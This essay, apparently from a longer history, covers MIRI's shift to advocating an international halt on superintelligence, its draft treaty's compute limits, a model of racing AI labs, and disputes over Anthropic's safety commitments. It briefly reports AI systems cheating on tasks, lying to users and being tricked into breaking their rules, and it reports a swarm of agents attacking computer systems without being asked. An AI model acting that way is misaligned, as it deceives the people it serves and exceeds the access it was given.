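He focused on training because inspectors have a chance of finding it. A company needs thousands of chips working together for weeks or months to train a leading model. Once the model exists, people can run copies in many places on far less hardware.

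The call for airstrikes attracted most of the attention. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* lists it among the radical calls that made Yudkowsky one of the most controversial people in the AI debate. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. This follows from his other beliefs, since he had long thought that civilisation would recover from a nuclear war and he expected a superintelligence to kill everyone. But he was asking other people to risk a war on the strength of those beliefs, and a government that did not share them would see an airstrike as an unprovoked attack.

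### Why MIRI changed its strategy

During 2023, MIRI adopted a new strategy that put policy and public communication ahead of research, which Bourgon explained in January 2024. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. If governments would not agree, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

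Bourgon said MIRI made the change because it had grown even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because its attempts to talk to the public had gone better than expected.

The first reason came partly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which impressed some staff more than they had expected. The models made it seem more likely that companies could build a world-destroying AI with few or no new ideas. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected general AI in nine years, though one said 52 years.

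Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and many people with no background in AI reacted quite sensibly to the danger. The heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, majority leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. This was a real change from 2001, when Yudkowsky had thought that a well-informed and level-headed campaign against AI was close to a fantasy.

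MIRI had not come to think that a treaty was likely. "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us," Bourgon wrote, but every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. Yudkowsky had once defended building AI in the same way, as the best chance available, and later decided that this was not a good enough reason. It is a better reason for a campaign than for an AI. Launching a badly designed superintelligence kills everyone, whereas a failed campaign may leave the world roughly where it was. (In 2001, of course, he had argued that it would leave the world worse off.)

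One colleague at MIRI added a dissent to the update, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that MIRI should aim it at safety standards. Over the next few years, the colleague expected more from persuading people inside the AI companies than from regulation. A reader predicted that MIRI would fail to gain political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

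MIRI's own technical work shrank. When a forum user, Roko, asked what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team replied that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) wondered whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute needed another new name, now that it wanted a global ban on research into machine intelligence.

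In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, published in May, Duleba (2024) stated the objective as "Shut it Down". MIRI would try to persuade the major powers to end the development of the most advanced AI everywhere. Duleba accepted that MIRI might lose some invitations by being this blunt, but thought a reputation for straight talking mattered more.

### A governance team and a book

MIRI also started a Technical Governance Team in 2024 to work out how a halt could function. In a paper of May 2025, the team compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

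- Countries build an off switch and probably use it for a long halt.
- The United States runs a national project to get there first.
- Governments regulate lightly and leave development to companies.
- Rival states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the team concluded that only the halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Governments can agree on an off switch more easily than on a halt, because a government can want an off switch without having decided that it will ever need to use it.

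In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, for any superintelligence that a company or country builds with methods similar to today's. The book became a bestseller, and Congressman Brad Sherman held it up in the House in January 2026, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled in an anniversary post.

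*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) had set out MIRI's reasoning in steps a month before the book came out. It argues that AI progress does not stop at the human level, and that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals. Those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, because nobody knows how to give an AI the right ones, and an entity that powerful with the wrong goals would be lethal. It also argues that governments can still prevent this if they act aggressively enough. Much of the argument depends on the claim about wrong goals, which is the claim most of MIRI's critics attack.

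### The draft agreement

On 18 November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team released the text of an example treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition of states and start as the only two members of its executive council. Each state in the coalition would ban superintelligence at home and help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere.

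The main rule limits the total number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train an AI:

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve the training and monitor it |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low enough that nobody could legally train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous AI.

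The coalition has to know where the chips are to enforce the limit. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building.

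A rough calculation shows how the limit on chips and the limit on training fit together. Suppose that each H100 manages half of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Then 16 of them perform

16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁵

operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a small private cluster could therefore break the rule about approval fairly easily, and the outright ban only with great patience. A hundred such clusters linked over the internet could in theory do it in two weeks, but the owner would have to acquire 1,600 chips without attracting attention.

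The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Approved training could use only approved methods. Harmless applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

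Countries that stayed outside the coalition would get no AI chips. If any country, member or not, began working towards superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. The draft includes a process for settling disputes, to keep members from using these measures needlessly.

The halt could last for decades. It might end once alignment researchers had years of successes behind them and agreed on methods that worked for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, and would put some sensitive information at risk. They also admit that governments do not yet want it, and suggest introducing it in stages.

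### The one enforceable rule

In 2003 Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific rule in enough detail to enforce it. The limit on training meets that part of the challenge. It is also better designed than Hibbard's answer, a limit on a machine's speed, because a builder can't get around a limit on total computation by running a slower machine for longer.

The research ban is closer to the kind of law Yudkowsky used to mock, because somebody has to decide whether an idea about algorithms leads towards superintelligence. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that compliance is hard to verify when harmless and dangerous AI work look alike.

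Under Yudkowsky's challenge, the rule also had to improve humanity's chances if a government really tried to enforce it. Whether a ban does that depends on what happens if it fails. By the earlier formula, the ban's chance of success must be greater than 1 − b/f, where b is the risk of building AI and f is the risk after a failed ban.

In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. If the chance without a ban is 90%, a ban is worth trying when its chance of success is above 10%, even if a failed ban would make extinction certain. The case for trying one therefore depends little on whether Yudkowsky was right in 2001 about the damage from failed bans.

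Scher and colleagues try to persuade people who are less worried by arguing that even a 10% risk of extinction would justify the agreement. This holds if a failed ban leaves the risk at 10%. But if failure drives AI development into secret projects and doubles the risk to 20%, the ban needs a better than even chance of success to reduce the overall risk.

During a long halt, people would also die whom a good superintelligence might have saved. If we count only people now alive, as in the earlier calculation for a year's delay, a twenty-year halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 15 percentage points to be worthwhile, because about 15% of them would die in the meantime. A halt couldn't achieve that if the risk were only 10%, but it easily could if the risk were 90%. This calculation favors the builders, and anyone who also counts future generations, or expects less from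 superintelligence, should accept a much longer delay.

### What MIRI still believes

MIRI changed its mind about how soon anyone would learn to make AI safe and whether politicians would listen, but not about what a superintelligence would do. In May 2026, it still considered catastrophe the most likely outcome "if anyone, anywhere builds a superhuman artificial intelligence using present methods" (MIRI, 2026).

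The draft agreement would be hopeless without the visibility of computer hardware, which Bourgon did not list among the reasons for the new strategy. In 2010 the institute still thought that AI was probably a software problem. A commenter on the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* brought up Yudkowsky's old expectation that a small group would write a seed AI, and complained that he had repeatedly played down the importance of computing power. This is a fair criticism of him as a forecaster. The importance of computing power is also why a ban now looks possible, because no treaty could have stopped the small groups he used to imagine.

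MIRI's leaders still want humanity to develop superintelligence one day, and Bourgon wrote that they would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if that never happened. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should first make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by uploading their minds, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Yudkowsky had rejected uploading in 2000 as too slow, an objection that a long enough halt would remove. But readers of the update pointed out that an uploaded human with superhuman powers could also destroy the world, even by accident.

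MIRI's present view of inevitability is less simple than its slogan. The draft agreement is about the "premature" creation of superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues hope for a good result when it is "eventually developed". They do not deny that somebody will build it sooner or later if civilisation survives, but they reject the founders' second premise, that nobody can put it off for decades.

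MIRI also thinks a successful halt is improbable. In 2025 Bensinger and colleagues said they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. So MIRI expects somebody to build superintelligence unless governments intervene, but it refuses to treat that as a reason to build one itself. When Bourgon appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking, one topic was whether "resignation itself" is part of the danger. It can be, since a government that believes nobody can stop AI will not try, though this doesn't make the belief false.

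### Would governments cheat?

The usual objection to any AI treaty is that China or the United States would sign it and carry on in secret. Scher and colleagues assume that the two governments do not trust each other, so their agreement lets each check the other independently. They reject voluntary registration of chips because each side would assume that the other was hiding some.

Inspectors would have to be extremely reliable. If ten countries or companies start secret projects and inspectors have a 90% chance of catching each one in time, the chance of catching all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Scher and colleagues credit the nuclear non-proliferation treaty with limiting the number of countries that have nuclear weapons, but four countries that never joined or later left the treaty still acquired them. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence would be about as dangerous as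 a massive nuclear war, so a similar record would not be good enough.

Their best answer is that a government that understands the danger has no reason to cheat, because its own superintelligence would kill its own people. This helps only if governments believe it. A government that signs because of sanctions but privately thinks MIRI is wrong has a strong reason to continue.

A country could also break the agreement openly, by leaving it and using the chips it already has. If the coalition had destroyed the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to start again. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI. That choice makes the agreement easier to accept but leaves less time to respond when a country breaks it.

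### Better algorithms

Limits on computing power weaken as researchers make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. If that continued, after about five and a half years a cluster of 16 H100s, too small to be inspected, could run for a year and match a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today, which is a hundred times the agreement's limit. Ordinary home computers would eventually be dangerous as well.

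This is why the agreement bans research, although Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They also worry about sudden jumps in progress. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different kind of AI might need so little computing power that the limits would be useless.

Governments could misuse the power to watch researchers and control computers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it might put a superintelligence under the control of one to ten people, but that is a reason to fear both the present course and the government powers. They suggest narrow powers, open procedures and joint control by several countries. These safeguards might help, but China and the United States would have to agree to them.

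The research ban has become harder to enforce since they wrote it. They thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that AI capable of automating much of its own development would require controls on running models as well as on training them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude already leads a sizeable part of the company's AI research. Interviewing ten thousand human researchers is less useful if a company can also run ten thousand artificial ones. Governments could still control the large data centres that run the best artificial researchers, but they would have to inspect what the chips are doing far more closely.

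### Would a ban favour the reckless?

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a ban would hand the lead to whoever ignored it. Scher and colleagues agree about bans by a single country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about everybody else, they would gain perhaps a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore treat Yudkowsky's objection as a reason to make the ban worldwide and enforce it strictly.

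Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between trusting an agreement that a secret project may be breaking and abandoning it to build a superintelligence themselves. If enforcement gradually failed in this way, a government would again face the founders' argument for building first, and might have less time to think about it.

Some people would rather halt later, when the danger is more obvious and more voters are frightened. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and that there will be more chips and more secret data centres by then. Both points are sound, but a scare might be the only thing that gets governments to sign an agreement, so MIRI has reason to prepare the text now even if nobody adopts it for years.

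### Would safety be easier than MIRI thinks?

If companies can make superintelligence safe as they go along, a halt of several decades would waste a great deal. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on stories and analogies instead of evidence, and for holding a theory that no observation could refute. The three run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but this doesn't make their criticism wrong.

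Defenders of the book reply that nobody can collect data on a catastrophe that would leave no one to study it, and that a logical argument about the future can still be good. They are right, but an argument with several steps also needs some evidence of how AIs actually behave. Scher and colleagues offer more of this evidence, pointing out that users can still trick current models into breaking their rules, and that models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts.

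This shows that companies have not solved the easier version of the problem, but not that a superintelligence would kill everyone. The same models mostly do what people ask, which is more than Yudkowsky's early writing would lead you to expect. Nobody has evidence about whether an AI that no longer needed anyone's approval would still do so, and a number such as 90% is a judgment rather than a measurement.

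Some also hope that AIs will do the alignment research themselves, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies were much more careful, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". They worry that early AIs may not be clever enough to solve the problem, and that cleverer ones are more dangerous to create and harder to trust.

In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a plan meant to avoid both the gamble and the halt. It calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, with companies in several countries moving towards superintelligence over a decade or so instead of a single year. One supporter, Larsen, told Axios that the current course was "really scary". The slowdown would need much of the same monitoring as MIRI's agreement, since somebody would still have to find the chips and check how they were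 being used. The two plans differ over whether people can learn to make AI safe by carefully building it, a question Shane Legg and Yudkowsky disputed in 2008.

### The campaign in 2026

MIRI's position had much more support by the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain. The next day Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported Jacob Coxon's public resignation. Later that month, world leaders called for restraint at the United Nations. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

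The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in *AIpocalypse Now* that rational decisions usually become impossible once everyone is talking about an issue, and he gave the sudden rush to slow down AI as an example. This is a reason to be careful about what governments sign, but it is a weak argument against a proposal that had been public for ten months before the rush.

MIRI kept trying to reach both officials and the public. In June MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and six papers by the governance team. In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign planned for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) objected that the campaign's film appealed to people's fear of extinction without explaining what superintelligence was or why it would cause extinction. Viewers who already distrust AI companies may not need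 the explanation, but an advert that persuades only them does little to widen support.

MIRI compiled statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures for officials, and updated the collection on 13 October. MIRI argues that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. This counters the claim that China would never talk, although a government may be willing to talk and still refuse to let foreigners count its AI chips. In September the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported the start of a dialogue on AI between the United States and China, the two countries that must agree first under MIRI's plan.

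## The same reasoning in the companies that built AI

MIRI now wants governments to restrain companies whose founders gave much the same reasons for building AI as the Singularity Institute gave in 2000. People at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic expected somebody to build very powerful AI even if they didn't, and thought it would turn out better if they were involved. OpenAI's founders were also reacting to DeepMind, and Anthropic's to OpenAI, so the argument for building it first repeatedly led people to start competing companies.

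### DeepMind

The institute unintentionally helped DeepMind get started. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at its Singularity Summit in 2010, the year they founded the company with Mustafa Suleyman. Through the Summit they met the technology investor Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors, at a party at his house. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, talked to him about chess instead of asking for money. Thiel invited them back to describe their company and became an early investor. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

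In his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, Legg had already argued for making the first powerful AI as safe as possible instead of waiting for a proof of benevolence. His argument was the same as the founders', except that it set a lower standard for the AI.

### OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, in a message that became public through Musk's later lawsuit and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would earn what they might at a start-up. (Yudkowsky's *Plan* had taken 400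 kilobytes to get from the same premise to a similar proposal.)

Altman worried about who would own the AI, whereas Yudkowsky had thought it hardly mattered which group won the race, because the AI's design would settle the future. Musk cared about ownership even more than Altman did. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

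The two men also relied on rules, whereas the institute had relied on a theory. In June 2015 Altman planned a public letter about constraints on AI, to be released once the laboratory was under way. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. In an email that November, which OpenAI later published, Altman proposed that the nonprofit's board would have to consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had feared that his directors would interfere. But a veto over releases doesn't help if an AI becomes dangerous before its release, and a board may find its powers hard to use. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

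OpenAI's founders soon found that they needed more money than a charity could easily raise. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit announced an initial commitment of $1 billion but received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The company later raised money from investors.

### Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders neglected safety and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some of Altman's own colleagues now wanted someone other than him to build AI first, just as he had wanted someone other than Google to do so six years earlier.

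Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions had, perhaps starting within a decade, and that it was not confident this would go well. It argued that researchers needed to work with the most advanced models to make them safe, which is close to what Legg had told Yudkowsky. In a later passage, which kouteiheika quoted on the forum Hacker News, Anthropic summed up the founders' argument by calling its work "a calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", safety-focused laboratories should be at the front.

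Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made clear that he does not think everything depends on winning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that good practices are possible and its competitors copy them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. The founders thought a project gained nothing by coming a close second, but Amodei thinks it could still have improved the winner's practices.

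The three companies kept different parts of the original argument:

| The institute's premise | DeepMind (Legg's view) | OpenAI in 2015 | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody will eventually build superhuman AI | Shares it | Shares it | Shares it |
| Nobody can stop that | Doesn't expect anyone to | "Almost definitely" shares it | Thinks stopping is infeasible, but slowing down is possible |
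| The first superhuman AI settles the future | Thinks it probably will | Adds that it matters who owns it | Replaces it with influence over the whole industry |
| A small group can build it and make it benevolent | Aims to make it as safe as possible, without waiting for a proof | Replaces the small group with a large laboratory under a nonprofit board | Replaces the small group with a large company that learns safety by building |

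All three dropped the idea of a tiny team with a finished theory, which was also the first part of the plan to fail at the institute.

### A model of the race

If several careful groups each join the race to keep out a careless one, they may make one another careless. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, together with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put this into a small mathematical model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, define it like this:

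- There are n teams.
- Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

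The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s. Suppose that one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the cost are equal:

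se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

The chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en.

When μ is 1 and the teams hate losing as much as possible, so that e is also 1, two teams each settle on a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises it to 67%. If there are only two teams and their enmity falls to 0.5, both take full safety precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

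Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. With μ still at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

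Knowledge makes things worse because teams can use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak can make up for this by skimping on safety, and a leader that sees a rival just behind has to skimp to stay in front. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Altman complained in November 2026 that AI companies were in a "race dynamic in the fog of war", though in the model such uncertainty makes the race less dangerous.

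More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, adding a third team reduces the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and with three teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

The percentages don't describe real companies, since nobody can measure μ or e. The model also leaves out time, although being early may be dangerous in itself. But Armstrong and colleagues drew sensible advice from it. They thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge, and that building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims would reduce enmity. The opposite happened with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were started by people who distrusted an existing team and had left or opposed it.

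### When joining helps

All the teams in the model care equally about safety, so a newcomer is just one more competitor. Anthropic would object that it is more careful than the others. A slightly different calculation allows for a more careful newcomer.

Let d be the risk of disaster if you stay out. If you join, you have a chance p of building the first AI, and your AI carries a risk a. Your presence also changes how your rivals behave, so that their AI now carries a risk r. Joining makes the world safer when

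pa + (1 − p)r < d

Suppose the risk is 40% if you stay out of the race, and your own AI would carry a risk of 20%. If the extra competition pushes your rivals' risk up to 50%, joining is worthwhile only if you have more than a one-in-three chance of winning. If they instead copy your precautions and their risk falls to 35%, joining helps even if you are certain to lose.

The figures are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. Unless the newcomer is very likely to win, the case for joining depends mainly on how the newcomer affects everyone else. The founders hardly considered this in 2000, when their institute was too small for anyone to race against.

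There is evidence of both effects. OpenAI was founded partly to keep Google from building advanced AI first, but its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led Google to rush out its own chatbot. On the other hand, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which tied its precautions to how dangerous its models became. OpenAI published a comparable framework within a few months, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024.

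Companies can also copy one another in weakening their safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its precautions fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to be transparent and to match rivals' safety efforts. But if every company promises only to match the others, none of them has to act first. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development puts pressure on companies to loosen their commitments again.

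### Does believing it make it true?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, rejects the companies' premise. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," he wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argued that regulation changes what companies find profitable, and so what they build. On this view, people who say nobody can stop AI help make that true, especially if they are building it.

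How much a belief in inevitability raises the chance that someone builds advanced AI depends on how many groups could build it. Suppose three companies could, and the belief raises each one's chance of going ahead from 30% to 90%. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 66% to 99.9%. With a hundred such companies, it would be practically certain even at 30% each, so the belief would make almost no difference. The institute's founders in 2000 expected many groups to be able to build it. Only a few companies can now afford to lead, so the charge that the belief is self-fulfilling is much stronger against them than it was against the founders.

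Amodei's views show how quickly such a belief can change. In January 2026, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He argued that even slowing the technology substantially was untenable, because the recipe was so simple and authoritarian countries would carry on. By September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace" (Amodei, 2026).

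He gave two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. Under his plan, companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff, democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf.

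None of this shows that a slowdown will happen, and in November Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". But three of the people best placed to keep the race going had said they were open to slowing it. In January Amodei had taken it as given that they would go ahead, though that was partly his decision and theirs.

A related charge is that the institute sped AI up. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate general AI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this because Yudkowsky wanted OpenAI shut down, but he is well placed to know what influenced him. The Summit's part in DeepMind's funding also supports his account.

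"More than anyone else" goes too far, though. The breakthrough in image recognition that started the boom in neural networks came in 2012 from researchers at the University of Toronto, who owed nothing to the institute. Google was already hiring such researchers. The institute probably had less effect on whether anyone would build powerful AI than on who led the field and perhaps, by a few years, on when it would happen. That is still unwelcome for people who later decided they needed more time. They had told the world that superhuman AI was possible, enormously powerful and coming anyway, and some of their readers concluded that they should build it themselves.

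### A place at the front

The companies reply that staying out would have left the field to people who cared less about safety. Amodei adds that safety researchers need strong models to study. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models, he says, offer almost endless insight, and he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

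This is a good answer to anyone who thinks researchers could have finished the job in theory first, since MIRI tried that for years and didn't succeed. But researchers can study a model without building the next one. Amodei's own proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies would let people who don't build models closely examine the best ones in the world. The need for experiments is therefore a stronger argument for giving researchers access to leading models than for having another company build them.

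Influence is harder to get from outside. Amodei says new recruits often chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also notes that the White House has advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It is hard to tell how much of this was Anthropic's doing, since governments had just seen several alarming incidents, but governments do listen to a company of its size.

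He admits that although a leading company can do more to pull others up, "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, so a company could stay a little behind the best model and accept less influence in return for less acceleration. Anthropic has instead risked more acceleration in return for more influence. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

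Much of the dispute between MIRI and Amodei about racing is about how difficult safety is. MIRI thinks the trade is never worth making, because it expects a superintelligence built with present methods to be fatal whoever builds it. In the calculation above, a is then about as high as d, and winning achieves nothing. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks it matters a great deal whether an authoritarian state gets there first.

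Nate Soares, MIRI's president, nevertheless judged Anthropic by its own beliefs. Writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he said he was not confident whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you can do it more safely than the competition. But he thought that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". This is a fair test of the argument from inevitability. Anyone who builds something dangerous only because nobody can stop it should be looking for somebody who can, and should be delighted to find them.

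By that standard, Anthropic did better later in 2026 than it had in February. In June it said that AI companies, including itself, should be ready for a coordinated slowdown, according to Scientific American. In November Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little human help. It is less clear that the company is doing everything in its power, since it is still developing the models that make the slowdown urgent.

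### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a signed statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* objected that Anthropic was racing to be first with self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that people might lose control of such AI or that a few might use it to gain too much power. It accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that suited it, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company."

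In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety added that Anthropic was presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). The center also cited the commitment to pause that Anthropic had dropped in February. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

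The signers include Soares, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The statement doesn't call for stopping AI, and people who disagree that much could not all have signed it if it did. It acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company. That makes the statement a better argument against trusting Anthropic than against the company's existence, since the others would still be racing if Anthropic closed.

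Anthropic has answered its critics in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show that "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remained true to its vision. Amodei promised at the stock exchange on 19 November that the company would not train or release its systems faster than it could ensure they were safe and controllable. He said it would "not bend to either business nor political pressure".

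The pressure will be considerable. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and each of the seven founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR. A trust meant to protect the company's mission can appoint four of the seven directors, but the founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them.

Amodei's promise is also hard to reconcile with Kaplan's explanation in February that stopping alone would help nobody. If Anthropic decides that its next model isn't safe and OpenAI keeps going, Anthropic will have to give up either the promise or its place among the leading AI companies.
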